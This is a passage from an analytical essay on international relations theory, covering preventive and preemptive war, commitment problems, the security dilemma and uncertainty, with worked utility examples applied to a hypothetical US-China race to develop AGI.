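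This illustration is the author's own and adds the damage from a strike to the same example. Suppose either state can strike now. A strike destroys half the prize, so a successful attacker gets 5,000 units instead of 10,000. A failed attacker gets 1 unit, the same as losing the race. Utility is again the base-10 logarithm of resources, so a successful strike is worth about 3.7 and a failed one 0. The alternative is a treaty that splits the 10,000 units evenly. If the treaty breaks down, both states return to the race with the same odds as before.

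If the treaty is sure to hold, it is worth 3.7, the same as a successful strike, so a strike only matches it when success is certain. If the treaty has a 50% chance of holding, it is worth 2.85, the average of 3.7 and the 2 that the even gamble is worth, and a strike needs a 77% chance of success to match it. If the treaty is sure to fail, a strike only has to match the gamble, which takes a 54% chance of success.

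The same calculation for a state that is already ahead or behind gives very different thresholds:

| Chance of winning the race | Success a strike needs if the treaty always fails | If it holds half the time | If it always holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| 50% | 54% | 77% | 100% |
| 20% | 22% | 61% | 100% |

A state that has fallen behind and trusts no treaty will take almost any strike that improves its odds. It became Powell's declining side when the veil of uncertainty lifted. A treaty with even a 50% chance of holding raises its threshold for striking from 22% to 61%, a much larger change than for the leading state. On these numbers, making promises more reliable mainly prevents attacks by the state that expects to lose.

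With even odds and no advantage in attacking, neither state would strike, even if every treaty were worthless, because a strike with a 50% chance of success is worth about 71 guaranteed units and the race is worth 100. Distrust alone is not enough to cause a war between equals. One of them must also think that attacking would give it better odds than racing. The security dilemma describes the special danger that arises when striking first is itself an advantage.

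The thresholds are low largely because the states have logarithmic utility. Halving the prize lowers the value of winning only from 4 to 3.7, because these states care far more about not ending up with 1 unit than about how much they win. A war would have to destroy 99% of the prize before a strike that was certain to succeed was no better than the even gamble. If the states valued every unit equally, a certain strike that destroyed half the prize would be slightly worse than racing at even odds, because it would yield 5,000 units and the race yields 5,000.5 on average. The risk aversion that makes insurance so attractive also makes the destruction caused by war less of a deterrent to an attacker that expects to win.

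A failed strike could also leave the attacker worse off than losing the race would. When no treaty can hold, retaliation that left a failed attacker with a tenth of a unit would raise the chance of success a strike needs from 54% to 64%.

Powell argues that rivals can bargain even over a prize that cannot be divided. A decisive advantage is such a prize, since only one side can have it. War over an indivisible prize is a lottery that also does great damage, so both sides would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds and no fighting. A race that neither side sabotages comes close to this. Powell compares a peaceful lottery to binding arbitration, which is cheaper than going to court but useless if the loser can go to court anyway. The difficulty is again commitment, because the side that sees itself losing may attack instead of accepting the result.

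### Bargaining over power itself

Powell's rising state can promise its rival only a share of the prize, and the promise fails because the state will become too strong to be held to it. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the state does not agree to become less strong. If it gives up weapons or territory today, it will be able to take less later, and its rival does not have to trust its word.

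He shows this with a model in which two states bargain in each of two periods over a territory and, separately, over the resources that decide who would win a war. When they can divide both as finely as they like, they never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. Chadefaux concludes that shifting power cannot by itself explain war. Something must also have stopped the two sides from making a deal to prevent or offset the shift.

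In the worked example, the declining side attacks because its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by 0.5. If the rising side gave up enough capability to hold the increase to 0.31, nearly two-fifths less, the declining side would have no reason to attack. The rising side would get nothing in the first period, but its later shares would be worth about 4.4 today, compared with 2.4 from a war.

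States have made bargains of this kind. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, whose navy was on course to overtake Britain's, gave up 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his country's fleet at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. The European Coal and Steel Community, which began in 1951, put the industries that France and Germany would need for a war under a common authority. This let Germany grow without becoming a military threat that France could not see coming.

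Some of Chadefaux's cases are less reassuring. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister ordered his troops back 10 kilometres from the German border, and within days the two countries were at war. Japan signed the Washington treaty too, gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving, and attacked the United States in 1941. A state that has given up capability can often rebuild it. Chadefaux's model has only two periods, so it can hardly account for rebuilding, and it assumes that nobody can arm in secret.

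Chadefaux responds to the worry that such bargains are rare by arguing that the most successful ones may leave no trace. A state that expects its neighbours to fight over a new fleet may never build it. This is a fair point about the historical record, but it makes his claim harder to test, because a state that never built a fleet may not have wanted one.

He says that bargaining over power can fail. Some sources of strength, such as experience, morale and technical knowledge, are nearly impossible to hand over. He thinks this matters less than it seems to, because these assets are usually useful in war only when combined with material ones, which a state can limit. Other sources of strength cannot be divided. For example, a state close to its first nuclear weapon cannot offer to acquire half of one. Giving up the programme may be so large a concession that the state becomes the side with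 reason to fear the future, but a smaller concession may not satisfy its rival.

The problem is hardest to solve when what makes a state strong is also something it wants, such as territory or economic growth. Chadefaux says that China might not be willing to grow more slowly just to reassure its neighbours.

Fearon had studied this case in 1996, in a model where each piece of territory a state gains makes it more likely to win a war. He found that the two states never fight as long as small concessions lead only to small changes in power, even though the state giving up territory can foresee further demands. The rising state takes just enough territory each time to leave its rival indifferent between conceding and fighting. Peace breaks down if one piece contains something, such as a mountain pass, that suddenly changes the military balance. Powell adds that this shift has to be fairly large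 if war destroys a fixed share of the prize. If war destroys a fifth, the shift has to raise the chance of winning by at least a quarter to make war certain.

Chadefaux shows that Fearon's peaceful result also depends on both sides being equally patient. A patient rising state can concede a great deal today because it expects to win the losses back as it grows. An impatient one will concede less, so a declining rival that cares more about the future may prefer to fight. Chadefaux suggests that the most dangerous pair would be a rising democracy and a declining autocracy, assuming autocrats can plan further ahead, but he warns that a government's patience is hard to observe.

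Other parties can also prevent a bargain. A navy small enough to reassure one rival may be too small to deter another, and voters or generals at home may refuse to give up the ships. Chadefaux's bargain also requires the rising state to hold itself back, but rivals who do not yet know which of them is rising cannot tell which should do so until the odds have shifted.

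## The case from mutual fear: rivals who would rather share but dare not

A state that wants nothing from its rival and does not expect to decline can still have a reason to attack if it fears that the rival will attack first. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes described this motive in 1651, in the *Leviathan* chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*.

Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting or by joining with others, so nobody is strong enough to feel safe. Where no common power keeps everyone in check, people distrust each other, which Hobbes calls "diffidence". He thinks the most reasonable protection is then "anticipation", which means mastering others by force or trickery until nobody left could be a threat. He adds that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their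 safety requires. Those who would happily live within modest bounds cannot survive for long against such people by defence alone, so they have to expand too.

Buchanan's citizens agree on fair rules because none can be sure of ranking highest. The people Hobbes describes are just as evenly matched, but they are dangerous to each other because they do not know what their neighbours are about to do.

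The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described it as a vicious circle that arises wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them. The historian Herbert Butterfield, writing at about the same time, stressed that governments caught in the dilemma struggle to recognize it, because each feels its own fear vividly but cannot feel its rival's. Knowing that it means no harm, a government concludes that a rival arming against it must be planning an attack.

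Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes a Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. On that reasoning, a Soviet objection could only be evidence of Soviet aggression.

### The stag hunt

Jervis explains the dilemma with a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If a group of hunters all stay at their posts, they will trap a stag and eat well. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a poorer meal and lets the stag escape. They all prefer the stag, but each will stay only if he expects the others to stay. He may doubt this even if he knows what they prefer, because one of them might give in to temptation or fear that another will.

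In a stag hunt, a player does better by betraying the other only if the other is likely to betray as well, whereas in the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying whatever the other does.

The treaty between the United States and China becomes a stag hunt if striking first gives an advantage. The numbers below are the author's own illustration. Suppose both states will honour an even split unless one of them attacks. As before, war destroys half the prize, so victory brings 5,000 units, the same as an even split, for a utility of 3.7. Defeat brings 1 unit, for a utility of 0. A state that strikes while its rival waits wins 80% of the time. If both strike at once, each has an even chance of winning.

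| What a state does | Its utility if the rival waits | Its utility if the rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 3.7 | 0.2 × 3.7 = 0.74 |
| Strikes | 0.8 × 3.7 = 2.96 | 0.5 × 3.7 = 1.85 |

Striking a rival that would have waited costs the state 3.7 − 2.96, or 0.74. Waiting for a rival that strikes costs it 1.85 − 0.74, or 1.11. If q is the chance that the rival will strike, waiting is better when:

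(1 − q) × 0.74 > q × 1.11

This is true when q is below 0.74 ÷ 1.85, or 40%. So even a state that would much rather share should attack if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to attack.

If the first mover wins only 60% of the time, striking a waiting rival is worth 2.22 and being struck while waiting is worth 1.48. A state then loses 1.48 by attacking a rival that would have waited, and 0.37 by waiting when the rival attacks, so the threshold rises to 1.48 ÷ 1.85, or 80%. In this example the threshold is always twice the first mover's chance of losing. If striking first gives no advantage, even a state that is almost certain it will be attacked does better to wait.

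Risk aversion, which affects many of the earlier results, makes no difference here because every outcome is either 5,000 units or 1. The threshold does depend on how destructive war is, and would rise from 40% to 59% if war destroyed 90% of the prize.

### When fear feeds on itself

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the general form of this calculation. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he asked whether two rational players could be driven to attack solely by fear of each other's fear. In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), a man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the man is about to shoot, the man may think the burglar thinks so, and either may fire in self-defence.

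Schelling found that a small initial fear does not grow with each round of this reasoning if both sides calculate calmly and know the basic risks. He gave each player a known chance of attacking when it should not, whether through madness or by mistake. If neither player's chance is high enough to justify an attack by the other, both can see this and neither has anything to fear beyond that original risk. If one player's chance is too high, the other should strike first, and the player with the high chance, expecting this, should strike as well. In the example with an 80% advantage, a 39% chance that one government will attack irrationally adds no further danger, but a 41% chance makes war certain.

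Fear does build up when danger automatically makes people more likely to attack. This happens if the man and the burglar can each see that the other is nervous. Schelling shows that it can also happen between rational governments that rely on imperfect warning systems. A warning system may miss an attack or report a seagull as a bomber. For a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will usually accept more false alarms, which makes it more likely to attack by accident. Its rival then has good reason to accept more false alarms too.

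Suppose, to continue the author's illustration, that each side has a 10% chance of attacking by accident, plus half the chance it sees of the other attacking. The chance of attack rises from 10% to 15%, then to 17.5%, and settles at 20%. If each side reacts more strongly, adding four-fifths of the other's chance instead of half, the chance of attack rises toward 50%, passing 40%, the point at which even calm governments should strike.

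Schelling's remedy is for states to make surprise attacks harder, including their own. He compares them to distrustful business partners who put separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. Similarly, a rich state may gain by buying its rival a better warning system. The two could also agree to react more slowly to alarms, but such a deal is hard to check because it depends on how long each side would wait to confirm an alarm in an emergency.

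### How easy it is to attack, and to look peaceful

The 80% and 60% figures stand for what Jervis calls the offence-defence balance. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy a rival's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. Geography and technology largely determine the balance, though nobody yet knows whether advanced AI would favour attack or defence.

Jervis separates the temptation to strike first from the cost of keeping up with a rival's forces. He argues that if a dollar of attacking forces can be offset with less than a dollar of defence, an arms race will tend to die out. For example, if 50 cents is enough and each side offsets the other's latest increase, $100 million of new arms leads to responses of $50 million, then $25 million, and so on, until the two sides have spent about $200 million in total. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, each response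 is larger than the last.

Governments' beliefs about the balance between attack and defence can matter more than the balance itself. Before 1914, they remembered how quickly Bismarck had won his wars and expected the next one to be short too. Each side thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. Once the war began, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the armies had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches, which would not have given the other side more reason to strike.

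Nuclear weapons have much the same effect as a strong defence, even though neither side can stop the other's missiles. If each side can still retaliate after being attacked, neither gains by striking first.

Fear also depends on whether observers can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A state can defend itself with forts but cannot use them to invade another state. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours', which made an invasion harder in either direction. When rivals can see such differences, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming them, and an aggressor has to buy different weapons, which reveals its plans.

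The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga doubted that anyone could distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, because a weapon's character depends on which end of it you are looking at. Egypt needed anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its attack on Israel in 1973. Hitler built fortifications, and his foreign minister explained in 1936 that they would keep France from helping Central Europe. Jervis replies that although few weapons are useful for only one purpose, many are still clearly more useful for one than for the other.

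He combines the two conditions into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and are tempted to strike first. | States still alarm each other, but all of them can be fairly safe at once. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
| **Preparations look different** | Peaceful states can recognise each other and get warning of an attack, but aggression may succeed. | Doubly safe. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors give themselves away. |

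Jervis uses Europe before the First World War as his example of both extremes. Its leaders acted as though they lived in the most dangerous world, but he argues that they would have been in the safest one if they had understood their weapons.

This makes the theory hard to test, because a researcher must choose between measuring the real balance and measuring what governments believed it to be. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) judged the evidence that offensive advantages cause war to be mixed. Jervis admits that his theory does not easily explain how the European powers got through several earlier crises without fighting.

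### Signals that only a peaceful state would send

If rivals are afraid because they cannot tell whether the other is peaceful, peaceful states have good reason to show that they are. The political scientists Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser have developed this objection into a more hopeful account of the security dilemma. Because an aggressor can also claim to be peaceful, a convincing signal has to be an action that a peaceful state can accept but that would demand too great a sacrifice from an aggressor, such as giving up weapons that are useful mainly for attack.

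A hypothetical example shows how much a signal might achieve. Suppose a state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is an aggressor that will strike, and a 50% chance that it is peaceful and will wait. With an 80% advantage for the first mover, the state should attack. Now suppose the rival scraps some of its offensive weapons. If 90% of peaceful states would do this but only 20% of aggressors, the chance that the rival is an aggressor falls to 18%, and the state should wait. If 70% of aggressors would do it to lull their victims, the chance falls only to 44%, and the state should still attack.

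A gesture large enough to convince a rival may also expose the state that makes it. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island and could safely wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and might have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states before they became a threat. States in Austria's position most need trust, but they also risk the most by offering it first. One way to reduce that risk is to divide a large exchange into many small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats.

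A government's signals are also evidence only of what it wants now. Jervis warns, too, against being too willing to believe that a rival is merely frightened. British leaders assumed that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War, and they tried to conciliate him for too long.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon makes the more basic objection that mutual suspicion does not by itself explain why the two sides fail to settle. Levy and DiCicco raised a similar objection to power-transition theory. Fearon's point is a fair criticism of the stag hunt, in which peace is just as stable as war if both sides expect peace.

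Powell's answer is to treat preemptive attack as another commitment problem. Suppose that the two states value every unit equally, that war destroys only a fifth of the prize, and that the first mover still wins 80% of the time. Striking first is then worth about 6,400 units on average, more than the 5,000 from an even split. Both states should strike even if each is certain that the other would have waited, and each will end up with about 4,000 units on average. Both would do better with the split, but neither can promise not to move first. Signals of peaceful intent would not help, because states with these preferences are in a prisoner's dilemma.

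### Few wars start with a preemptive attack

The historical record is a serious problem for the argument from fear. According to a Carnegie Council article, the political scientist Dan Reiter counts only three preemptive wars in the past century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on its neighbours in June 1967. The First World War may not belong on the list, since Levy thinks German leaders in 1914 acted mainly to prevent Russia's rise.

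Lindley's *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* uses a broader count and gives a larger number. Its best estimate is that 29% of the 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19% to 33% depending on how one classifies the cases. The two counts follow different rules and cover different periods, but if Reiter is even roughly right, most of those 23 wars must have been preventive. Expected decline would then be a much more common reason for striking first than fear of an imminent attack.

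The small number of preemptive wars does not prove that the danger was small. The United States and the Soviet Union replaced vulnerable bombers and missiles partly because they had recognized the temptation to strike first. Jervis thinks that the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had known how exposed their forces were. Counting wars also leaves out the crises in which a government considered attacking and held back. Still, near misses support the theory only if there is evidence of how close they came to war, and three cases are too few to show that fear alone often leads to war.

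### Arming and racing without an attack

Fear can do a lot of damage even if nobody attacks. Hobbes wrote that war includes the known willingness to fight as well as the fighting. He compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on each other, because kings keep forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries.

A British army memorandum from 1903, which Jervis quotes, is an example of this reasoning. Britain and Russia were both considering railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no safer. The memorandum therefore recommended building. It did not mention the possibility of neither side building, which would have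 left both just as safe and saved the money.

Governments can race on weaker suspicions than they would need to start a war, because a race need not destroy anything. In the author's example, suppose the two states can speed up their AI programmes instead of attacking. A state that races while its rival holds back has an 80% chance of taking all 10,000 units, which have a utility of 4. Its expected utility is therefore 3.2, and its rival's is 0.8. If both race, each expects 2. A state loses 0.5 by racing when its rival would have held back, compared with 0.74 for a mistaken attack, and loses 1.2 by holding back when its rival races. It should therefore race if it thinks there is more than about a 29% chance that its rival will, whereas it should attack only if it thinks the chance of its rival attacking is above 40%.

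These thresholds apply to states that would rather share. If the two governments valued every unit equally, each would race regardless of what it expected the other to do, because an 80% chance of 10,000 units would be worth more to them than a certain 5,000. Reassurance would not stop them, because they would be racing for gain rather than from fear.

Jervis thinks leaders who do not understand the security dilemma are especially likely to arm too much. They see money as the only cost of new weapons, so when in doubt they buy more to be safe. When the rival responds, they take it as proof that they were right to worry.

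## Does uncertainty itself cause attacks or restrain them?

Suppose the United States and China cannot agree on a treaty, and neither knows which of them will win the race to AGI. As before, waiting for the result has an expected utility of 2, while attacking an equally strong rival has an expected utility of 1.85. Each state has an even chance of winning either way, but the winner gets less after an attack because war destroys half of the 10,000 units. Not knowing their future rank therefore gives neither state a reason to attack.

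If whichever side gets bad news would attack later, waiting loses its benefit, but attacking now is still no better than waiting. Suppose next year's news will give one side an 80% chance of winning the race and the other 20%, while a war would still be an even fight. The side with the 20% chance would attack, because continuing the race would be worth only 0.8 to it. Both sides can foresee this, so waiting now means fighting next year, which is worth 1.85, the same as attacking today.

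### Before either side has the weapon

The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe proved a more general version of this result in *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), which studies two states that bargain while a new military technology spreads. Each state may acquire the technology by chance in any period, and neither can promise not to exploit it. One of their examples is early nineteenth-century New Zealand, where a Maori tribe could get muskets when a European ship happened to land nearby. Tribes with muskets then attacked tribes without them, which Bas and Coe attribute to preventive motives.

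Their model also covers the time before anyone has the technology. At that stage, a state that fears the future attacks only if:

p − c − Δp × δ/(1 − δ) > 1 + δS

Here p is its chance of winning a war now, c is what war would cost it in each period as a share of the prize, and δ is the discount factor. Δp is the average change it expects in p by the next period, which is negative if it expects p to fall. S is the benefit it expects from having kept the peace if the technology arrives in the next period.

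If the two states expect good and bad news to cancel out, Δp is zero, and the condition cannot hold because p is at most 1, war always costs something and S is never negative. The states will therefore keep the peace at this stage, even if both are sure that war will follow as soon as one of them gets the weapon.

A hypothetical example shows how much imbalance it takes to change this. Suppose that the two states are equally strong when both or neither have the weapon, that a state that alone had the weapon would win 90% of wars, and that war would leave each side worse off by a tenth of the prize in every period. The discount factor is 0.9, and whichever state gets the weapon first will attack before the other can copy it.

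| Worried state's chance of getting the weapon next period | Rival's chance | Does the worried state attack now? |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | No |
| 20% | 30% | No |
| 15% | 35% | Yes |

The two AI powers have a much smaller margin before they prefer to attack. Either one would rather attack if it expects an even fight but puts its chance of winning the race below about 46%. Bas and Coe's states value every unit equally, so the damage from war weighs more heavily on them than on the risk-averse AI powers.

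Bas and Coe think the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours fits their model because it broke out before any of them had a deliverable nuclear weapon. Reiter counts it as an Israeli preemptive attack. Bas and Coe's model implies that worries about Israel's nuclear programme also played a part, which supports historical work they describe as controversial.

They also argue that war at this stage becomes less likely when states cannot forecast the next technology. Such states will find it harder to conclude that their rivals will benefit most.

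### Not knowing how far power will shift

In most bargaining models, including the one behind Powell's condition for war, both sides know exactly how much power will shift. Bas and the political scientist Robert Schub dropped this assumption in *Peaceful Uncertainty* (2017). In their model, states have to estimate future power from past and present capabilities, their own and their adversaries', and they keep updating these estimates. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. Bas and Schub conclude that a sudden advantage, which many theorists regard as a dangerous window of opportunity, threatens peace less than it seems to. Their statistical tests on power shifts and interstate wars support the model.

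Powell's example can show why. The declining side attacks if it is sure that its rival's chance of winning a war will rise from 30% to 80%. Suppose instead that it thinks this shift might happen next year, and that otherwise nothing will change. To the declining side, peace is worth 4.24 if the shift comes and 7.84 if it doesn't, while an immediate war is worth 5.6. It should attack only if it thinks the shift is more than 62% likely. A researcher who studies a case in which the shift happened, and assumes that everyone foresaw it, will expect a war that leaders at the time had good reason to avoid.

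By the same reasoning, a state that puts the chance of a shift at 70% will attack, even though in three cases out of ten the shift would never have happened. Only the average shift a state expects matters in this example, so a 50% chance of a large shift is as threatening as a certain shift half the size. Uncertainty restrains a state when it makes a large shift look less likely, but it can also make a state fear a shift it would otherwise have ruled out.

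To test any of this, researchers need to know what leaders expected, but data sets usually record only what happened. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) built a statistical model of each state's future power and used its forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. They found that as a state's expected chance of winning a future war rises, its rival becomes more likely to start a war against it now.

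This supports the theory of preventive war, but Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025), in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, point out that Bell and Johnson's measure accounts for less than 1% of the variation in conflict. War is so rare that almost any single cause would explain little of this variation. Frendem and colleagues suggest another reason: a declining state may be able to stop the shift by making a generous offer and threatening war if its rival keeps arming. In their model, war and such a bargain are both stable outcomes under the same conditions. If real states sometimes fight and sometimes bargain in similar circumstances, the average link between power shifts and war will look weak.

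Dong's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Power Shifts* (2024), tests the effect of uncertainty more directly. Dong measured how uncertain states were at the time about future military power. Large expected shifts in power made war more likely, but this effect shrank as uncertainty about them grew. This is close to what Bas and Schub would predict, and it counts against the idea that states respond to an unclear future by attacking to be safe.

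### Not knowing who would win a war

Leaders can also be unsure how a war fought today would turn out. This uncertainty might make them cautious, or it might lead them to miscalculate and fight. Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, argue that it usually makes states cautious. Their measure of uncertainty includes both the strength of the two rivals and the other states that might join in. It is highest when several states are about equally powerful, since any of them could then decide the war.

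Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* reports that when uncertainty across the whole international system rises from the 10th to the 90th percentile, the estimated probability that a militarised dispute begins falls from 15.6% to 9.7%. The expected number of new disputes a year falls from about 11 to less than 1. These estimates adjust for alliances, shared borders, types of government and existing rivalries. At the regional level, the expected number falls by about three quarters, but some of the regional results for probability are not statistically significant.

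These effects are large, but the estimates compare periods when world politics differed in many other ways. The mechanism also depends on third parties. If two AI powers pulled so far ahead that nobody else could affect a war between them, the source of uncertainty that Bas and Schub measured would disappear.

Even when only two states matter, the outcome of a war between them can be uncertain. *Unfair fights* (Schub, 2017), a study of preventive war, argues that power shifts are most dangerous when a very strong state faces a weak but rising one, because wars against weak states bring smaller losses and have more certain outcomes. One version of the model measures a war's uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is one side's chance of winning. This is 0.25 for an even fight and 0.09 when one side has a 90% chance. A state that dislikes risk will therefore tolerate a larger power shift from an equal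 rival than from a weak one.

Schub tested the argument mainly on states whose rivals were pursuing nuclear weapons. His early poster on the project lists 113 cases involving nuclear programmes and 16 involving shifts between major powers. The measure of relative strength is a state's share of the two rivals' combined military spending. Egypt's share was 44% against Iraq, while the United States' share was 98% against Iraq. Going from Egypt's share to the United States' share raises the estimated chance of preventive conflict by 21 percentage points, from a baseline of 16%.

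Schub warns that states do not face looming power shifts at random, so something else about these pairs could explain part of the difference. His two reasons are also hard to separate, because a war against a weak state usually does the stronger side little harm and has a predictable outcome. The result shows that lopsided rivalries are more dangerous, but not how much of the danger comes from certainty. The poster presents this as good news for the United States and China, since only a large shift would break down bargaining between near equals. That is less reassuring if AGI might bring a shift that large.

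### When a rival can arm in secret

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro make the strongest case that uncertainty causes attacks. To find where dangerous power shifts come from, they counted how often the balance between two major powers shifted by more than 10% in a year. Economic and population change accounted for 5 of these shifts and military effort for 111. Large, rapid shifts therefore usually result from a government's choice. Kocher gives the example of Japan and Germany, which grew rapidly relative to America's economy but did not build powerful militaries or acquire nuclear weapons.

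A state's choice to arm can be deterred. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that peace always prevails if everyone can see whether a state is arming. A state that sees its adversary start a dangerous weapons programme will attack before it is finished, so the adversary, expecting this, never starts. In Powell's example, the rising side would pay for weapons and then face a war it could have fought without buying them.

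This argument fails if a state can arm in secret. If its rival attacked only with proof, the state would be tempted to arm and reveal the result once it was too late to stop. If the rival attacked at every suspicion, arming would be pointless, but then the rival would have no reason to attack. Neither pattern can last, so in models of this kind the state arms some of the time and its rival attacks some of the time. The rival therefore sometimes attacks a state that has not armed.

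The less a war would destroy, the less suspicion a state needs before attacking makes sense. In Powell's example, where war destroys 20% of the prize, the stronger side should attack if it is more than 62% sure that its rival is secretly arming. If war destroyed only 5%, that threshold would fall to about 18%, and at that level of suspicion more than four in five of the states it attacked would not be arming. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against targets that are not arming. An effective threat of war deters most states from arming, so most of those still suspected are innocent.

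They use this to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. On their account, the United States was willing to invade without conclusive evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It could not rule the programme out, and it expected winning a war to do it much less harm than facing the ambitions of a nuclear-armed Saddam Hussein.

This account doesn't easily explain why the United States attacked Iraq without letting UN inspectors, who had returned in late 2002, finish their work. If doubt had been the main problem, more inspections would have been an easy way to reduce it. Debs and Monteiro can answer that inspectors can find a weapons programme but can never quite prove that there isn't one.

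Alternatively, American leaders may have been too sure of themselves. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, argues that certainty promotes peace when the evidence justifies it, but that leaders and their advisers often treat their information as more precise than it is, which can make war more likely. He finds that this is most common when the officials who run a country's diplomacy have no part in the estimates and when leaders have no combat experience. Better inspections, which help a government that is in doubt, may not help in this case because an overconfident government may ignore the findings.

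The count of power shifts also has limits. A test that looks for changes of more than 10% in a year will miss the slow shifts over decades that can also cause war in Krainin's model. The test also requires separating military effort from ordinary growth, which may be difficult with AI. A company that trains a model to sell to businesses may be adding to its country's military power whether or not the government has decided to arm.

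### Hiding progress is different from hiding a programme

Bas and Coe agree that secrecy matters, but find that it can prevent attacks. In their model, everybody knows that the other side is trying to get the weapon, but not how close it is to succeeding. The United States was in this position before the first Soviet bomb. In June 1946 President Truman wrote a note to himself about building up a stock of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. He knew the Soviet Union was trying to copy the weapon, yet he did nothing to stop it, and the Soviets tested their own bomb three years later. Some historians stress that the United States was unprepared for another war or had moral objections to one. Bas and Coe think American leaders also held back because they expected the Soviets to take much longer.

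A state can put off an attack, and the losses of war, for as long as its rival's success seems far off. If it could see every step of the rival's programme, it would know when only one step was left, and would then have the strongest reason to attack. If it sees nothing, it can only estimate how likely the rival is to succeed, and that estimate may never be high enough to justify an attack. In the earlier example of the new weapon, a state that already has it should attack if its rival has more than about an 11% chance of acquiring it in each period. A rival whose chance never seems higher than 5% would not be attacked, but would still be more likely than not to have the weapon within 14 periods.

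Secrecy therefore protects the state that is catching up, at the expense of the state that will lose its advantage, but it does not work indefinitely. Dong models states that stall negotiations while they build up their strength, and finds that a rival will tolerate a short delay because it may be unavoidable. As the wait grows, the rival becomes more confident that the delay is deliberate and more willing to attack.

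In a later model by Bas and Coe, a state decides whether to pursue nuclear weapons while its rival has only imperfect information about the programme. The rival again waits to attack until success seems imminent. Sometimes the programme succeeds before the rival notices, and sometimes the rival attacks a programme that was nowhere near success. The model can produce both the restraint of 1946 and mistaken wars, depending on what the rival sees and when.

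### Agreements that have to survive the news

In most of these models, the two sides can renegotiate after power shifts. In *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024), the economist Sarah Taylor models what happens when they cannot. A government offers rebels a share of a country's resources. A random shock then makes the rebels stronger or weaker, and either side can accept the original division or fight for everything. Both sides value every unit of the resources equally.

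Suppose the offer is an even split and war would destroy a fifth of the resources. A side with probability p of winning can expect 0.8p of the resources from a war, which is more than half if p is above 62.5%. The split therefore survives only if the shock leaves both sides with between a 37.5% and a 62.5% chance of winning. If larger shocks are possible, no division can guarantee peace, even if the two sides start equally strong and the average shock is zero.

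In Taylor's model, when uncertainty is low, the government makes an offer that will hold whatever happens, because it can still keep most of what avoiding war saves. Above a critical level of uncertainty, it keeps more for itself and accepts some risk of war, because strong rebels would reject even a generous offer and weak rebels could not enforce one.

This is a more serious problem for the treaty between the United States and China than the earlier result about even odds. If the two states could renegotiate once they knew who had won, they would have less reason to fight, but the loser would get only what its remaining power could secure. The treaty insures the loser only if the terms stay the same after the winner becomes dominant.

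A fixed division is safer when war would be more destructive. In Taylor's model, an even split survives any shock if war destroys more than half of the resources, because even a state certain to win would end up with less than half. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage might win with very small losses. Taylor recommends monitoring to reduce uncertainty. This would help with hidden weapons, but inspectors cannot report which research approach will succeed if the researchers don't know.

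### What each kind of ignorance does

A declining state that does not know what its rival would do with greater power may attack even a harmless rival, but Yoder argues in *Hedging for Better Bets* that it need not. His model adds hedging as an option between trust and war, in which the declining state contains its rival in limited ways while watching how it behaves. Hedging reduces what a hostile state can gain by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. This works only if the declining state will still be able to respond to what it learns, and it would have little time to do so if its rival could go from parity to dominance in a single step.

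| What a state does not know | Effect on its motive to strike | What can change this |
|---|---|---|
| Who will end up ahead | None if the odds are even | It comes to think that the future favours its rival |
| How far power will shift | Weaker than if a large shift were certain | Signs that a large shift is close |
| Who would win a war now | Usually weaker | Moving first brings a large advantage |
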